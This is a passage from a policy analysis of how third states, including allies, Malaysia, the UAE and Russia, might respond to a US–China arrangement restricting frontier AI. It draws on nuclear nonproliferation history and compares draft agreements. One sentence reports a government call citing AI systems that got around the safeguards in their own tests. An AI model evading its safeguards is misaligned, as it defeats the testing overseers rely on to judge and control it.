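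These measures show limited distrust of China. Regulators mostly worried that DeepSeek would send users' data to China, where the authorities could demand it. The bans did not generally stop private companies from downloading DeepSeek's open-weight models and running them on their own computers, which sends nothing to China. South Korea allowed downloads of the app again once DeepSeek changed its privacy policy.

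Some governments have been similarly suspicious of American products. Italy blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023, and in early 2025 India's finance ministry told its staff not to use ChatGPT or DeepSeek for official work. But far more governments have barred officials from using DeepSeek than from using American AI.

Public opinion follows the same pattern. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. The median share was 53 percent for the European Union, 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China. The United States leads China, but neither has the trust of a majority in the typical country.

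The relevant figure for a joint regime is the share of people who trust both the United States and China. In a country with exactly these median figures, that share could be at most 27 percent, and it would be lower if some of those who trust China distrust the United States. However, the question was about regulating AI, and respondents may have been thinking of privacy or jobs. Someone who doubts that China regulates AI well could still want China to stop building more powerful systems.

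Opinion in Southeast Asia is more evenly divided. Every year, the ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore asks officials, academics and businesspeople across the region which of the two powers their countries should side with if they had to choose. In 2024, 50.5 percent chose China. In 2025, 52.3 percent chose the United States, although about seven in ten Malaysians still chose China. These respondents are closer to policy than the general public, but they were asked to pick a side, which most of their governments are trying to avoid.

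### Asking American allies to endorse a Chinese privilege

An American ally may tolerate American privilege in AI because it relies on the United States for protection and has some influence in Washington. It has neither reason to tolerate the same privilege for China. Japan and South Korea are within range of Chinese missiles, and Chinese territorial claims overlap with Japan's. Under a two-holder arrangement, both countries would have to declare in a treaty that China may have a technology forbidden to them.

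Japan and South Korea already accept something similar under the NPT, which recognizes China as a nuclear-weapon state. But China had the bomb before either country signed, and American nuclear weapons protect both against China. The United States has not promised to use its AI to defend an ally against Chinese AI, and it is unclear what such a promise would cover. If Chinese hackers used a frontier model to shut down Japanese ports, for example, American help might arrive after the damage was done.

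Allies would also fear a deal made without them, as West German politicians did when they complained of nuclear complicity between the superpowers. In July 1971 the Japanese government, which had followed Washington in refusing to recognise Beijing, got less than an hour's notice before President Nixon announced on television that he would visit China. Trump's remark about "the G2" was bound to revive allies' worry about being left out, whatever he meant by it.

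South Korea's conduct suggests that a state can side with the United States and still try to build frontier AI of its own. It helped to found Pax Silica but also wants to become one of the world's three leading AI powers. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 chips to South Korea's government and companies, and the government pays Korean teams to build large models. Segal finds the same ambition in Japan, India, the Gulf states and the European Union, which each hope to depend less on Washington and Beijing by gaining an advantage in chips, energy, data centres or talent. He doubts that they can succeed if frontier models keep getting more expensive, and thinks they would never catch up if AI began to improve itself rapidly.

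If he is right, these states would give up less by abstaining than they think. But governments act on their own estimates, and a government that is spending billions on national AI evidently expects to benefit.

Some allies could also withhold cooperation that the holders need. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that every leading chip factory uses, and South Korean companies make most of the advanced memory in AI chips. The United States could not limit the supply of computing power without these companies. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* notes that Europe has failed to turn ASML's position into bargaining power because it has no coherent chip policy. A demand to abstain from frontier AI might give European governments a reason to agree on one.

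### How buyers play suppliers off against each other

Other states have more to gain from dealing with both the United States and China than from siding with one. Gheorghe's theory of the nuclear market explains how they can use that position. In this theory, buyers want nuclear technology, suppliers sell it, and great powers try to regulate the trade. The United States and the Soviet Union regulated the market and also sold in it.

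Suppliers that know a lost sale will go to a rival lower their prices, offer better equipment or relax the conditions on how it is used. A supplier that insists on inspections risks losing the contract to one that does not. A buyer benefits from this competition even if it talks to only one supplier, because that supplier knows the buyer could go elsewhere.

India bargained successfully with both the United States and the Soviet Union in the 1950s. It said it would consider nuclear help from anyone who offered it without political conditions. In July 1955 its nuclear chief, Homi Bhabha, accepted an invitation to Moscow while the United States was arranging to set up a research reactor near Bombay. Indian officials would neither confirm nor deny that they had a deal with the Soviet Union, and later volunteered details of how generous Moscow could be. American firms eventually built India's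 first nuclear power stations, on better financial terms than Moscow would have given, and helped with its first plant for separating plutonium.

India played Western allies off against each other even more successfully. It signed an agreement with France in 1951 and let the British and Americans know. One British official worried that Britain was "running a bad third to the French and the Americans". In 1955 Britain supplied the design for a research reactor that was better than the French one and gave India more control. India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a Canadian reactor, separated with technology of American origin.

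A cartel of suppliers removes this advantage. The Nuclear Suppliers Group restricted sales of plants for enriching uranium and separating plutonium, and demanded stricter inspection of the reactors its members sold. In Gheorghe's account, any one member can block a sale. Whether great powers can build such a cartel depends on how many there are and how intensely they compete. The theory predicts that the bomb spreads fastest when several great powers compete fiercely, more slowly when there are two on better terms, and hardly at all when there is only one.

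| Period | Great powers | Rivalry | New nuclear-armed states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–74 | Two | Intense | 7 |
| 1975–90 | Two | Milder | 2 |
| 1991–2014 | One | None | 1, while South Africa gave up its weapons |

The table fits the theory, but less well than it seems to, because the first seven states include the United States and the Soviet Union themselves. Without them, a new nuclear-armed state appeared every six years on average in the first period and every eight years in the second, a small difference. Gheorghe's sales data are more persuasive. They cover almost every reactor and every enrichment or plutonium plant in the world, and show that sales of such plants collapsed after the suppliers' group formed.

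Early (2020), in *Article Review 136*, offers another explanation for the same trends, that the rules against nuclear weapons grew stronger over time. On this view, the NPT, nuclear-free zones and a 2004 Security Council resolution requiring all states to control exports would have slowed the spread regardless of relations between the great powers. Early thinks the next decade or two will test the two explanations, because Gheorghe predicts more nuclear sales and more nuclear-armed states in a world with several great powers.

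Gheorghe's theory implies that two powers in intense rivalry should regulate the AI market badly and that the technology should spread quickly, as it has. But if their relations improved, two powers should find it easier to coordinate than several would.

Gheorghe could treat each country as a single seller of nuclear technology because firms needed government approval to export it. But an AI company needs no licence to publish an ordinary open-weight model or sell access to one in most countries, so two governments could agree on a cartel and still fail to control the market. China's proposed export controls would close part of that gap, but they would exempt technology that is already public.

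### G42 gives up Chinese hardware

The UAE is the clearest AI case of a third state using this rivalry. Its leading AI company, G42, was founded in Abu Dhabi in 2018 and is chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the country's national security adviser. G42 bought equipment from Huawei and invested in Chinese companies while working with American ones. US officials feared it would pass American technology to China. In October 2023 the United States began requiring licences for exports of advanced AI chips to the UAE.

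G42 soon sided with the United States. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company was removing Chinese hardware and that "we cannot work with both sides". In early 2024 G42's investment fund sold its holdings in Chinese companies, including a stake in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In April Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board, under a security agreement that the American and Emirati governments helped shape.

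The larger rewards came later, in 2025. In May Trump visited Abu Dhabi and announced a data centre campus there with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. In November the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a generation that Washington does not let Nvidia sell to China.

This case fits Gheorghe's theory only in part. India kept its options open and played suppliers off against each other, while G42 was rewarded for giving one up. G42 could not wait for a better Chinese offer because Huawei had no comparable chips to sell in quantity. But the threat of Chinese supply still influenced the American side. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defended the Gulf deals by arguing that Huawei would take any market the United States refused to serve.

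The UAE also gave up less than Peng's words suggest. In September 2025 G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, an open-weight reasoning model. They built it on a model published by Alibaba and ran it on chips from Cerebras, an American company. The Emirati developers had given up Chinese hardware but could still use Chinese models for free and without anyone's permission.

The UAE's K2 Think was far smaller than a frontier model, but the country clearly wants to develop AI as well as use it. American chips were its reward for leaving China's camp. Under a nonproliferation agreement, the United States and China would ask it not to use those chips to develop frontier AI, the use that made them most attractive.

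### Malaysia's one-day Huawei project

Malaysia has tried to stay open to both countries, with less success. Its state of Johor, next to Singapore, has become one of Asia's main locations for data centres, and both American and Chinese companies have invested there. On 19 May 2025 the deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that Malaysia would be the first country to run Huawei's Ascend AI chips on a national scale, with 3,000 units by 2026.

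Less than a week before the announcement, the US Commerce Department had warned that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate American export controls. Sacks cited the announcement as proof that China was already competing for the market. The next day Teo's office withdrew her remarks about Huawei, and the government said the project was private.

Malaysia then moved towards the United States. American officials were drafting restrictions on chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand, and in July the Malaysian government began to require permits and 30 days' notice for re-exporting American AI chips. In October it signed a trade agreement with the United States that included promises to cooperate on export controls. But it continued to welcome Chinese investment and buy Chinese technology.

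Malaysia gave up the Huawei project and policed American chips, but these concessions did not protect it for long. The American rule of November 2026 restricted sales to both Malaysia and Singapore.

The UAE had more to offer than Malaysia. It could bring investment funds, cheap energy and a government that could order its main AI company to change course, and Washington badly wanted to get that company away from Huawei. Malaysia offered land, power and a convenient location, which its neighbours could also provide. Both cases suggest that rivalry gives a third state leverage only if at least one holder values its choice and the other can make a credible offer.

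### What buyers would lose

An example with invented numbers illustrates how a joint arrangement would affect a state choosing between the two suppliers. Suppose American computing is worth 10 to the state and Chinese computing is worth 7. Washington wants the state to promise not to train frontier models, which would lower the value of the American offer by 6, to 4. If China sells without conditions, the state will buy from China unless Washington drops its demand or adds benefits worth at least 3.

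If the two countries agree to impose the same condition, the Chinese offer falls to 1. The state now accepts the American offer at 4, and Washington doesn't have to add anything to it. The state has lost 3 compared with the unconditional Chinese offer, or 6 if Washington would otherwise have dropped its demand. It might well do all it could to prevent the agreement, then sign it once the holders had made it.

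How much a buyer loses from a joint arrangement depends on how good the Chinese alternative is. If Chinese computing is worth only 3, the American offer is already better even with the condition attached, so the buyer loses nothing. Chips are close to this case today because Huawei produces so few. States that want to bargain are counting on Chinese supply to improve. With models, they would lose something immediately, because good Chinese models are free to download and a joint ban would end that.

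If any member of a cartel could block a sale, as in Gheorghe's account of the nuclear cartel, Beijing could veto American chip sales to South Korea, and Washington could veto Chinese chip sales to Vietnam. Without such vetoes, each holder could quietly favour its friends. South Korea would probably prefer that risk to a Chinese veto over its chip purchases.

Developing states would also lose alternatives. Once the United States and China stopped competing, China would have less reason to offer them training and cheaper access, and the United States would have less reason to fund projects like Panama's. Third states would therefore need their benefits written into the agreement before they signed it.

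### The Paris Call and rules without the two holders

Some third states have tried to set rules themselves. Capri (2026) argues in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* that Europe, Canada, Australia and Japan must build institutions for AI safety because the United States and China will not. He suggests a treaty-based research organisation like CERN, the European physics laboratory. But he expects these countries to work with Silicon Valley first, since they depend on American technology and distrust Beijing.

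Two declarations in the autumn of 2026 partly followed this course. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. The version published by the President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), cites as a reason that AI systems had recently got around the safeguards in their own tests.

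The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, at a meeting held by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine signatory governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and Britain. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) lists six, without Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain. Neither the United States nor China signed, although Bessent took part in the discussions.

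The signatories promise to create a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. Companies commit to mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training. The declaration is weaker on incidents. Its signatories see value in sharing information about serious ones and in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The declaration contains no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it is too weak.

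Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, which are among the most important American developers, signed the Paris Call even though their government did not. No Chinese company signed, although China has dozens of developers. The agreement also depends on the signatories' goodwill. If a company broke its promise, France or Canada could restrict its business within their own borders but could not inspect its data centres in Texas.

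The Paris Call does not ask any state to abstain. The companies that signed it include Mistral of France and Cohere of Canada, which build their own models, and it defends the benefits of open-weight development. These governments evidently want a say over everyone's frontier AI, including American AI, and want to keep their own companies in the business. The halt version of a two-holder arrangement, with equal rules and some third states among the inspectors, would come closer to what they want than the privilege version.

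Third states are mostly joining several groups and using several suppliers, an approach Capri recommends for safety groups. Japan and Britain signed both the Paris Call and the San Francisco Declaration within about a week, if the Dutch list is right. The UAE has taken American chips and built on Chinese models. Rivalry between the two holders makes this easy because neither wants to drive a useful partner away.

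### If both holders asked at once

A state's choice between two suppliers shows which one it prefers, but not how it would respond if both demanded that it not develop frontier AI. The UAE preferred American chips to Chinese ones, but it may prefer having its own frontier model to using either country's. Officials also gave up little when they banned DeepSeek, since they could use American or local products instead, whereas refusing a joint demand could mean losing access to both countries' technology.

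Third states might therefore give in more easily than their present conduct suggests. Malaysia backed down over Huawei within a day, under pressure from only one holder. If China had supported the American demand, Malaysia would have had no rival holder to turn to, just as West Germany had none over the NPT.

Joint pressure from the United States and China could equally unite states that now compete with one another for chips and investment. Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the UAE have memory chips, chipmaking machines, energy and money that the two holders need, but they have had little reason to pool these while each could make its own deal. India refused to sign the NPT although both superpowers supported it, and lost nuclear trade for decades as a result. A government that regards frontier AI as essential to its security might accept a similar loss.

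The holders could learn more by first asking states that receive their best chips to report, but not limit, any training run above an agreed size. A state that expected to abstain would lose little by agreeing. If South Korea, France or the UAE refused even to report, a request to stop would have little chance of being accepted.

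## Russia: recognised in nuclear law, behind in AI

Russia is a recognised nuclear-weapon state under the NPT, has about eight times as many warheads as China, and can veto any sanctions in the Security Council. But under an agreement that let only the United States and China hold frontier AI, Russia would have the same duty to abstain from it as Brazil or Japan. Although Moscow helped write the nuclear rules that other countries had to accept in the 1960s, it would now be asked to accept AI rules written by two countries that Russian leaders regard as peers.

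### A year behind the American frontier

Russia's best-known models are GigaChat, made by the state-controlled bank Sber (Sberbank), and YandexGPT, made by the internet company Yandex. In October 2026 Anton Frolov, who runs generative AI at Sber, told the state news service Vesti that Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones and perhaps 12 months behind the best American ones. He blamed poor access to advanced chips. Sber's chief executive, German Gref, also put the lag behind China at six months and said he feared it would persist, according to the radio station Govorit Moskva.

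Both men were rating their own company's products, and outside evidence is less favourable. To Vima's *Putin Wanted AI Supremacy*, a Wall Street Journal article from late 2025, reports that the best Russian model ranked 25th in user voting on the Russian-language version of LM Arena, below older versions of ChatGPT and Gemini. Stanford HAI's count of notable models for 2025 includes none from Russia.

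Figures for Russia's total AI compute are scarce. Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country* estimates that all countries except the United States and China together had about 10 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025, and that even Germany, Japan and France played marginal roles. When Yandex announced its three supercomputers in 2021, they had about 3,800 Nvidia A100 chips, equivalent to roughly 1,200 H100s. Russian companies have bought more chips since then, so this figure is a minimum. The UAE's G42 has permission to buy up to 35,000 chips that are two generations newer than the A100.

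The war has also damaged Russia's data centres. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit Sber and Yandex sites that held about 11 percent of the country's data centre capacity, and full repairs could take six months, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). Yandex told CNews that its supercomputers had survived and that it was moving them to new sites.

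Russian officials say that at least 100,000 technology specialists left in 2022 and have not come back. Emigration, sanctions and a small home market explain Russia's position in AI better than its political system does. *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* (Kiselev, 2026) also argues that countries where a small circle holds all the power stagnate technologically, but China is an obvious counterexample.

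### Dependence on Chinese chips and models

The Wall Street Journal found that Russia's imports of AI chips and similar parts in 2024 were 84 percent below their prewar level. The share from China and Hong Kong rose from 22 percent in 2021 to 92 percent in 2024 because other suppliers left. These figures imply that shipments from China and Hong Kong also fell, by about a third. Trade records miss smuggled chips, so the real decline in imports may be smaller.

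China has few chips to spare. In May 2026 the Reuters journalist Gleb Bryanski reported that Gref hoped to run GigaChat on Chinese chips, but that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba were rushing to order Huawei's best chip. Epoch AI (2026) attributes every Huawei AI chip to Chinese customers because it has no evidence of significant sales abroad. Chinese factories also refuse to make Russian-designed processors because they fear American sanctions, according to The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*.

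Chinese models are much easier to get. Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026, Yandex's own models processed 54 percent of the text on its cloud platform, Alibaba's Qwen 21 percent and DeepSeek 13.5 percent. T-Bank, a large private bank, built its models on Qwen and says this saves up to 90 percent of the cost of building them from scratch.

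The Russia Program argues that Russian companies cannot train large models from scratch. Sber says it trained GigaChat 3 Ultra, which it published in November 2025, from scratch, although the design is close to DeepSeek's. The Russia Program's claim is probably too strong, but Russia would fall further behind if Chinese companies stopped publishing their models.

### What Moscow says about sovereignty and rules

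In November 2025 President Putin called independence from foreign AI systems a matter of "state, technological and value sovereignty". At the same annual conference on 26 November 2026, RIA Novosti quoted him as saying that Russia must not again face a situation in which someone presses a button "and everything stops working", a reference to the Western companies that left after the invasion of Ukraine. He also warned that foreign suppliers could covertly use their programs for their own ends.

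In 2017 Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Anadolu's *Putin, yabancı yapay zeka teknolojilerine bağımlılık konusunda uyardı* reports that he now thinks having the most advanced AI no longer guarantees technological superiority. His deputy chief of staff, Maxim Oreshkin, has said that how a country uses a model matters more than how good it is. These remarks would make it easier for Moscow to accept a limit on frontier development, but officials of a country that had fallen behind would say the same things anyway.

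In May 2026 Putin said that Russia was one of only three countries able to develop their own AI models. This is false, because South Korean and French companies have also developed theirs. Bryanski and Fabrichnaya report in *Russia's Sberbank offers AI model to Global South states* that Sber is marketing "sovereign AI" to developing countries. A Sber executive conceded that such a model would at first be less clever than DeepSeek, but said it would "align with your values".

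There is less evidence of what Russia wants from global rules. It has endorsed the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation's "equal right to develop and use AI" and accepted the agreement that founds China's AI organisation. In December 2024 only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against a UN resolution on autonomous weapons, which 166 states supported. At the 2026 conference, according to RT, Putin said that Russia must itself control the safety, quality and behaviour of its foundation models, a position that would be hard to reconcile with foreign inspectors.

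None of these statements deals with a ban on frontier development, so Russia's likely response to a ban has to be inferred from its interests and its conduct in other disputes.

### A veto with limited reach

Russia could veto Security Council sanctions on a state that broke the agreement. It could also veto a resolution requiring all states to control exports of AI chips, like the one the Council passed for weapons technology in 2004. But the United States and its partners already deny Russia chips without any UN resolution.

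In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, while China abstained. The panel closed, but the sanctions stayed in force because they had no expiry date, and later that year 11 governments set up their own monitoring team. Russia could end inspections under an AI agreement in the same way if the inspectors needed a new mandate from the Security Council every year. If the holders kept the inspectors outside the UN, Russia could not shut them down, though it could still deny them legal authority over states that had not joined.

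Russia's UN Security Council veto would be more useful to other countries than to Russia. Moscow could, for example, offer to protect Iran from UN sanctions over a secret AI project, but Iran would still need chips, which Russia could not supply.

### Shelter for people and copied models

Russia might also host companies or researchers who wanted to escape the agreement. It has land and energy, and its constitution forbids the extradition of its citizens. But a company that moved its training there would have to bring its own chips, in numbers that would be hard to hide. Ukrainian drones have also shown that Russian data centres are not safe.

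Copies of existing models are a more serious danger, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. A stolen frontier model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take up about 1,000 gigabytes. Each of Yandex's A100 chips holds 80 gigabytes, so 16 chips could run one copy, with some memory left for the computation. The 3,800 chips in Yandex's supercomputers could run more than 200 copies.

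Each copy of a stolen model would run fairly slowly, and Russia would need to steal another model to keep up as the frontier moved. A few hundred copies could still do a good deal of harm in cyberattacks. Chip controls would not prevent this, so the holders would have to protect their companies' models against theft. If they had agreed to a halt, a single stolen model would stay useful for years.

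### The price of Moscow's assent

Russia has a record of linking its cooperation on nonproliferation to other matters. In May 2010, while the Security Council was preparing new sanctions on Iran, the United States lifted its own sanctions on Russia's state arms exporter. Russia voted for the Iran resolution in June, but American officials denied that the two decisions were connected. In March 2022 Russia held up talks on reviving the Iran nuclear deal until it received written guarantees that sanctions over Ukraine would not affect its nuclear work in Iran. The guarantees were narrow and did not loosen the sanctions on Russia's wider economy.

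Verdier's model of nuclear bargaining helps estimate what Moscow might ask for. In the earlier example, a state needed a reward of 4 to join when building the technology cost 4 and staying out carried a penalty of 2. Washington has already imposed most of the penalties available to it on Russia. If that leaves the penalty at 0, Russia would need a reward of 6. But frontier AI would cost Russia far more than it costs a country that can buy chips freely. If the cost is 9 and the penalty is still 0, the reward needed falls to 1.

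On material grounds, Russia might accept little in return for giving up frontier AI, since it can hardly build it anyway. The model leaves out pride and Russia's ability to obstruct the agreement even after deciding not to compete. Moscow would probably ask for sanctions relief, limits on American missile defence or a successor to New START.

Most of those concessions would have to come from the United States, but European governments have their own sanctions, which Washington cannot lift. The holders could not sensibly offer chips, since the shortage of chips keeps Russia from the frontier. They could instead relax restrictions on banking, aircraft or energy. Ukraine and its supporters would object that Russia was being rewarded for giving up a frontier AI industry it did not have.

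### Relying on Beijing

China could do more for Russia's AI industry than any other country could, but under a two-holder arrangement it would have promised not to help. Beijing could cut off the remaining supply of chips and end the publication of new Chinese models. Russian companies could keep using the Chinese models they had already downloaded, because nobody could switch those off, but the models would soon be out of date.

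China's threat to withhold supplies would therefore matter more to Russia than any new American penalty. But China might not carry it out. Russia is its most important partner against the United States, and the Soviet Union once overlooked India's nuclear test partly because India was useful against China. China might similarly let Russian companies train large models on Chinese chips. American officials would see that as cheating, and it could destroy the trust the arrangement depended on.

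For now, Beijing is only modestly tempted to supply Russia with chips, because it has not given Russia priority over its own companies. The temptation would grow if Huawei produced a surplus. Moscow also has reason to be cautious, because depending on China would only transfer control over its access to the technology from Washington to Beijing.

### Would weakness in AI make nuclear threats more likely?

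States that feel weak in one kind of weapon have often relied more on another. In the 1950s the United States used nuclear weapons to offset the larger Soviet army. Russia's conventional forces collapsed after the Cold War, and in 1993 Russia dropped the Soviet promise never to use nuclear weapons first. In 2018 Putin presented new nuclear weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as an answer to American missile defences. In November 2024 he widened the circumstances in which Russia says it might use nuclear weapons.

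Russia could follow the same pattern if it were far behind in AI. Its generals might fear that American AI could find their submarines and mobile missiles or break into their command systems. They could respond by keeping more missiles ready to launch or by giving local commanders more authority to fire. Either would make an accidental war more likely. James Fearon doubts that even very advanced AI would make a successful first strike possible, but this would reassure Russian planners only if they agreed.

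Russia's nuclear threats would be less useful against the agreement itself. Few governments would believe that Russia would start a nuclear war over the right to train a model it lacks the chips to train. When Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, hit data centres that held a tenth of Russia's capacity, Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. An American attack would be far more dangerous. Since 2020 Russia's published policy has allowed a nuclear response to attacks on state or military sites if the damage would disrupt its nuclear forces. A data centre that trained AI models might also serve the military, and a government planning to sabotage it might not know that it did.

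### What the two holders could offer

The easiest concession would be for the United States and China to promise not to use AI against Russia's nuclear command systems, and not to sabotage Russian data centres without first raising the matter with Moscow. Nobody could fully verify the promise about command systems, but Russia would lose nothing by accepting it. The three-way nuclear dialogue announced in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 would be a natural place to discuss the concession.

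Moscow might also care a good deal about status. The Arms Control Association reports that before that summit Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov spoke of the three countries' wartime alliance. A permanent seat on the agreement's governing body, or a part in the inspections, would let Moscow present itself as having helped write the agreement. But France, Britain and India would ask for the same, and a Russian seat with a veto would give Moscow more power over the agreement than its AI industry would justify.

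The holders could address Putin's fear of being cut off by letting Russia run a capable model in its own data centres. They would have to assume that Russian engineers would copy it, so they would probably offer one well behind the frontier. Russia can already download similar Chinese models for free, so the offer would be a weak inducement unless the agreement also stopped companies from publishing models.

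A common ceiling on capability would suit Russia best, because Russian companies, like Chinese ones, could then close much of their gap. Under the privilege version, Russia would be consenting to a gap that kept growing. It therefore has good reason to support a halt and oppose a privilege, and it could argue for this in the language of equal rights that it already shares with China.

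## Draft agreements and what they assume about third states

The most detailed draft of an AI agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would set the kind of common ceiling that suits Russia. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to stop the race to superintelligence, published it in November 2025. It would halt frontier development everywhere, with the United States and China in charge. Other researchers have sketched agreements that would require much less of third states, or nothing. These drafts don't show that governments would sign, but they can be compared by what they would require and how they might fail.

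| Design | What the holders would do | What third states would do |
|---|---|---|
| Halt led by the two holders | Stop frontier training and inspect each other | Stop too, under rules made in Washington and Beijing |
| Nonproliferation with rules of use | Keep frontier AI, limit how they use it and share benefits | Abstain in return for access |
| Mutual limits | Accept verified caps on development | Accept the same caps |
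| International monopoly | Hand frontier development to a shared body | Rely on that body |
| One-sided inspection | The United States slows down and China inspects it | Nothing |
| Joint denial to criminals and terrorists | Adopt common safeguards and share warnings | Eventually adopt similar safeguards |

### A halt run by Washington and Beijing

The Institute's draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need permission, and smaller ones are unrestricted. People may keep using existing models but may not retrain them with more than 10²³ calculations.

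Within 120 days, members would have to put every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. It would take them a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. The draft also restricts research that would make training more efficient. Inspectors would check this partly by interviewing researchers, since the leading companies employ only about 5,000 of them by the Institute's estimate.

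An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, governs the agreement. The Council acts only when both agree, and either can veto the decisions of its technical staff. The two can also amend the agreement by themselves, while other members may only suggest changes. Under the NPT, by contrast, a majority of all members must approve an amendment.

Under this draft, South Korea could keep its Nvidia chips and run existing models on them. But a Korean company that wanted to train a model above the lower threshold would have to show officials all its code and data, then get written permission from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. If the company's suppliers wanted to buy a Dutch chipmaking machine, the United States and China would both have to approve the purchase.

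The training limits are the same for everyone, which answers much of the charge of hypocrisy, but enforcement is unequal. A surprise inspection needs the consent of the whole Council, so as the text stands China and the United States could each block one on their own territory, while South Korea could not. The holders would have to watch each other through routine monitoring and their own intelligence services.

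### Would nearly all other states join?

The Institute expects a coalition led by the United States and China to "attract nearly all other states" because of the two countries' influence and lead in AI. It also expects governments to want to join once they understand the danger. Members would get security and access to AI infrastructure, and reluctant states could face sanctions.

The promised access is a stronger reward than the NPT offered. Washington could supply civilian nuclear technology to states outside that treaty, but under the draft only members could normally buy AI chips. Outsiders could still rent computing in member countries, though members could end that too. The NPT also grew from 46 members in 1970 to 191, which suggests that an unequal agreement can become nearly universal.

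But that growth took decades, and India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined, all built nuclear weapons. The Institute argues that superintelligence built by anyone, even once, could kill everybody. By that standard, it is not enough for nearly all states to comply. Suppose ten third states could build frontier AI and each has a 95 percent chance of joining and complying. If the chances are independent, the chance that all ten do so is only about 60 percent. The coalition would have to stop any state that refused to join or broke the agreement, either by denying it chips or by force.

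Denying chips requires early help from the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, which could ask for a lot in return. A seat on the Council is an obvious request, since the draft allows the Council to admit states with "specific leverage over AI development". But each new member would have a veto, and a larger Council might be slow to agree when the limits had to change. Taiwan could not have a seat without Beijing's consent. The Institute suggests that Taiwan instead declare itself bound by the agreement and accept inspections, as it does for its nuclear facilities.

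Other governments would find the provisions on force harder to accept. If there is credible evidence that a state is trying to build superintelligence, any member may, as a last resort, sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities involved. The other members promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews the attack afterwards, but if the attacker was the United States or China, a reprimand would need the attacker's own vote. A government that joined would be trusting American and Chinese intelligence about its own data centres. The Institute cites attacks on Iraq and Iran as precedents, but neither country had nuclear weapons, unlike France, Russia and India.

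The Institute expects wide membership in a coalition whose leaders are deeply worried about superintelligence. That condition does not yet hold, and the Institute concedes that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough. If something convinced both governments, it would probably convince many others too, making wide membership much more likely. The prediction has little support if the American president opposes global AI rules.

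The draft therefore includes a slower route. The two governments would start with a joint declaration that included a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and banks. They would then tell each other about major training runs, while other states voluntarily reported their data centres and largest models. Before anyone asked third states to stop, those reports would show which of them were willing to cooperate.

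### Privilege, limits or monopoly

In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compare three broader designs. In the one they call NPT+, a few states keep the technology, agree on rules for using it and compensate everyone else. They consider this the most feasible because it has the strongest precedent and preserves the leading states' advantage, though they think it is too early to say which design would work best.

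NPT+ needs less intrusive inspection than a halt because the holders do not promise each other to stop. They mainly have to watch third states. A violation there would upset the balance of power less, because the tenth country to acquire a weapon changes that balance far less than the first.

This design is safe only if competition between the holders becomes less dangerous over time. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after a nuclear attack, additional warheads brought little benefit, and the two could agree to reduce them. But if every advance in AI keeps offering an advantage worth taking risks for, the United States and China could cause a disaster even if every third state abstained.

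Mutual limits would deal with that danger, but Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful weapon that had no substitute. Biological weapons were easy to renounce because nuclear weapons deterred better. The United States accepted limits on missile defence in 1972, when the technology barely worked, and withdrew from the agreement once the technology looked more promising.

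The Institute cites a possible counterexample, the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, under which the United States and other naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships. But they were limiting ships they already knew how to build, and they could still invest in submarines and aircraft. The treaty shows that great powers will sometimes destroy valuable weapons, but it is weaker evidence that they would stop developing a new one.

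Limits could also increase the number of countries in a position to cheat. If the leaders stop at a cap while other countries catch up, several may end up one step away from a breakthrough. A long halt would therefore have to restrain a growing number of capable third states, and each newcomer would increase the others' temptation to break the limits.

An international monopoly would avoid some of these problems by putting frontier development under one shared body. The idea comes from the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946, the basis for the Baruch Plan, which would have placed even uranium mines under international control. An AI version would control advanced chips instead. Inspectors would not need to judge what each country was training, because no country would have enough chips for frontier work. The body could build its data centres where any major power could destroy them, or require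 digital keys from several governments to start a training run.

This design would require the largest concessions from the holders, above all the United States, which would give up its lead. Third states might gain a share in decisions that the other designs leave to Washington and Beijing. But Emery-Xu and colleagues expect poorer countries to worry that a few powerful states would take control of the body and exclude them.

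### Deals between the holders alone

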